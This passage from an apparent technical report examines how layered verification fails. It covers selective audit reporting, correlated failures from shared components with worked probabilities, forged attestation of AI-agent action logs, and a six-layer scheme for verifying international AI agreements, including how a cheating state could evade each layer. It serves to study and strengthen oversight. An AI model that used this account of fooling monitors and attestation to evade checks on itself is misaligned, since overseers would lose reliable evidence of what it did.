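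A company can also run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Suppose a fuzzing run has a 70% chance of finding a certain flaw, and the company repeats it ten times with different random inputs. The chance that at least one run misses the flaw is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

Imamura recommends that verifiers specify the audit settings they require. For a test with random inputs, those settings should include the random starting value. Otherwise, the company could rerun the test with different values until it got a clean result.

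Someone who can forge reports from an accepted processor can also fake evidence of a build or audit that never took place. Imamura excludes physical attacks from the analysis of the protocol. Hugenroth and colleagues mainly used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which depend on Amazon's virtual machine software, so anyone verifying those builds must also trust Amazon.

### When several checks fail together

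Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

of attacks. If both rely on the same component, one fault in it can defeat both, and together they may miss as many as 10%.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let c be the share of attacks that defeat a component on which all the checks rely, and let r be the chance that any one check misses another kind of attack. Each check then misses c + (1 − c)r of all attacks, and k checks together miss

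c + (1 − c)rᵏ.

The table keeps each check's own failure rate at 10% and changes only how much of it comes from the shared component.

| Attacks that defeat the shared component | Missed by two checks | Missed by three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With a shared weakness of 5%, the third check lowers the chance that all the checks fail by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Adding more checks with the same weakness could never bring that chance below 5%. Repairing the shared component, or adding one check that doesn't use it, would lower it much more.

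In the systems examined earlier, many checks depend on shared components. With Reloader, the firmware's signature check and a remote policy that checked only the signer both relied on Microsoft's review. In WhatsApp's service, the launch digest and the log proof described the same image, so neither revealed the settings file that could load foreign code. On AMD's Milan processors, someone with the root seed can forge the processor's report and every software check that depends on it.

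The checks in MITRE's draft share one component, the program that evaluates the evidence. It runs inside the CVM or beside it, because the raw evidence may be private and can include gigabytes of kernel memory. If it shares a kernel with the programs it evaluates, an attacker who controls that kernel may be able to falsify both the image and runtime verdicts. Spina and colleagues also allow it to run at a higher privilege level within the CVM, in a deeper layer. They warn that someone who tampered with its policy could make it approve everything, and suggest measuring the policy too.

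*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes the same weakness in the signed logs that AI agents keep of their actions. The software that runs the agent also writes the log, so an operator who secretly replaces the model can still produce a well-formed record. Sokolov proposes including a hash of each action's outcome in a TPM report that also covers the model. In a small test, the verifier detected a changed model measurement, an old report and a forged outcome. The test used a software TPM, so it demonstrates the protocol but not the protection a chip would add. Sokolov acknowledges that real hardware would move part of the trust to the chip's manufacturer.

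Percentages like those above also assume that the attacker picks attacks at random. A capable attacker looks for the 1% of attacks that both checks miss and uses only those, so their chance of success can be higher than 1%. Independent checks still help because they leave fewer such attacks to find, and getting past each check may require different skills or access.

### Six layers for agreements between states

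An operator has the most opportunity to defeat a check when it is the party being checked. A government might agree, for example, to test powerful AI models for certain dangers before deploying them widely. It controls the buildings, the machines and many of the people involved, and may also influence the companies that make the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for such agreements. The plan covers only work that uses thousands of advanced AI chips for several months.

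An inspector would need to establish that the declared computing work is what took place, that the declared models, data and code comply with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. An ordinary attestation report covers only part of this, since a hidden data centre sends no reports.

| Layer | Relies on | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
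| Security features in AI chips | Chips | Approved software on each chip records traces of its work for confidential analysis |
| Network taps | Separate devices | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work |
| Analog sensors | Separate devices | Sensors measure power use, for example, to estimate the total work, while trusted computers repeat parts of what the operator declared |
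| Whistleblower programmes | People | Staff report violations through a protected, non-public channel |
| Interviews | People | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies |
| National intelligence | People | Each state uses its own human, cyber and signals intelligence |

The chip layer is the one most like other systems in this field. It depends on Secure Boot for each chip's system software. The chip's manufacturer normally decides which software to approve, but Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector could do this if the manufacturer isn't trusted. They expected existing confidential computing products to be hackable, and later attacks on Intel and AMD processors support that judgement.

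Baker and colleagues say that operators could probably get around the chip and device layers until researchers solve several problems. They say the chips need open, thoroughly reviewed security designs, manufacturers willing to adopt them, and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Even with trusted system software, researchers still need a way to identify an AI program that its operator has disguised.

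Network taps need software that can determine from intercepted data whether a cluster ran only the declared work. Sensors need good estimates of how much power that work should use, as well as tests for code and data designed to defeat a check that reruns only part of the work. Some of the monitoring hardware may not exist yet. Measures that rely on people could start much sooner, but their effectiveness is uncertain. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie.

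The layers are redundant so that verification does not depend on any one of these technologies or groups of people. Each complete layer is meant to verify compliance by itself. If a state secretly weakened its chips, the taps and sensors could still show that its data centres had done more work than it declared, and an employee could report it.

Additional layers help only if they cover the same possible violation. Suppose a set of checks detects 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden data centres. A state planning to cheat would build a hidden data centre, so the system would have about a 40% chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues therefore advise judging a verification system by whichever of its four tasks it performs worst.

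The six layers have been described as "largely independent", but some share important parts. To analyze their data, the taps and the sensors are both likely to need small computing clusters that each side trusts. Whistleblowing and interviews draw on many of the same employees, and some human intelligence may come from them too. If a state confines a violation to a few loyal people, all three could fail.

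As an illustration, suppose each layer misses half of all violations. Six independent layers would together miss

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

If the taps and sensors always failed together, and the three layers that rely on people also always failed together, the system would in effect have only three layers and would miss 12.5%. The true figure is unknown, partly because nobody has yet built and tested the full set. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes and trying to defeat each proposal before states rely on it.
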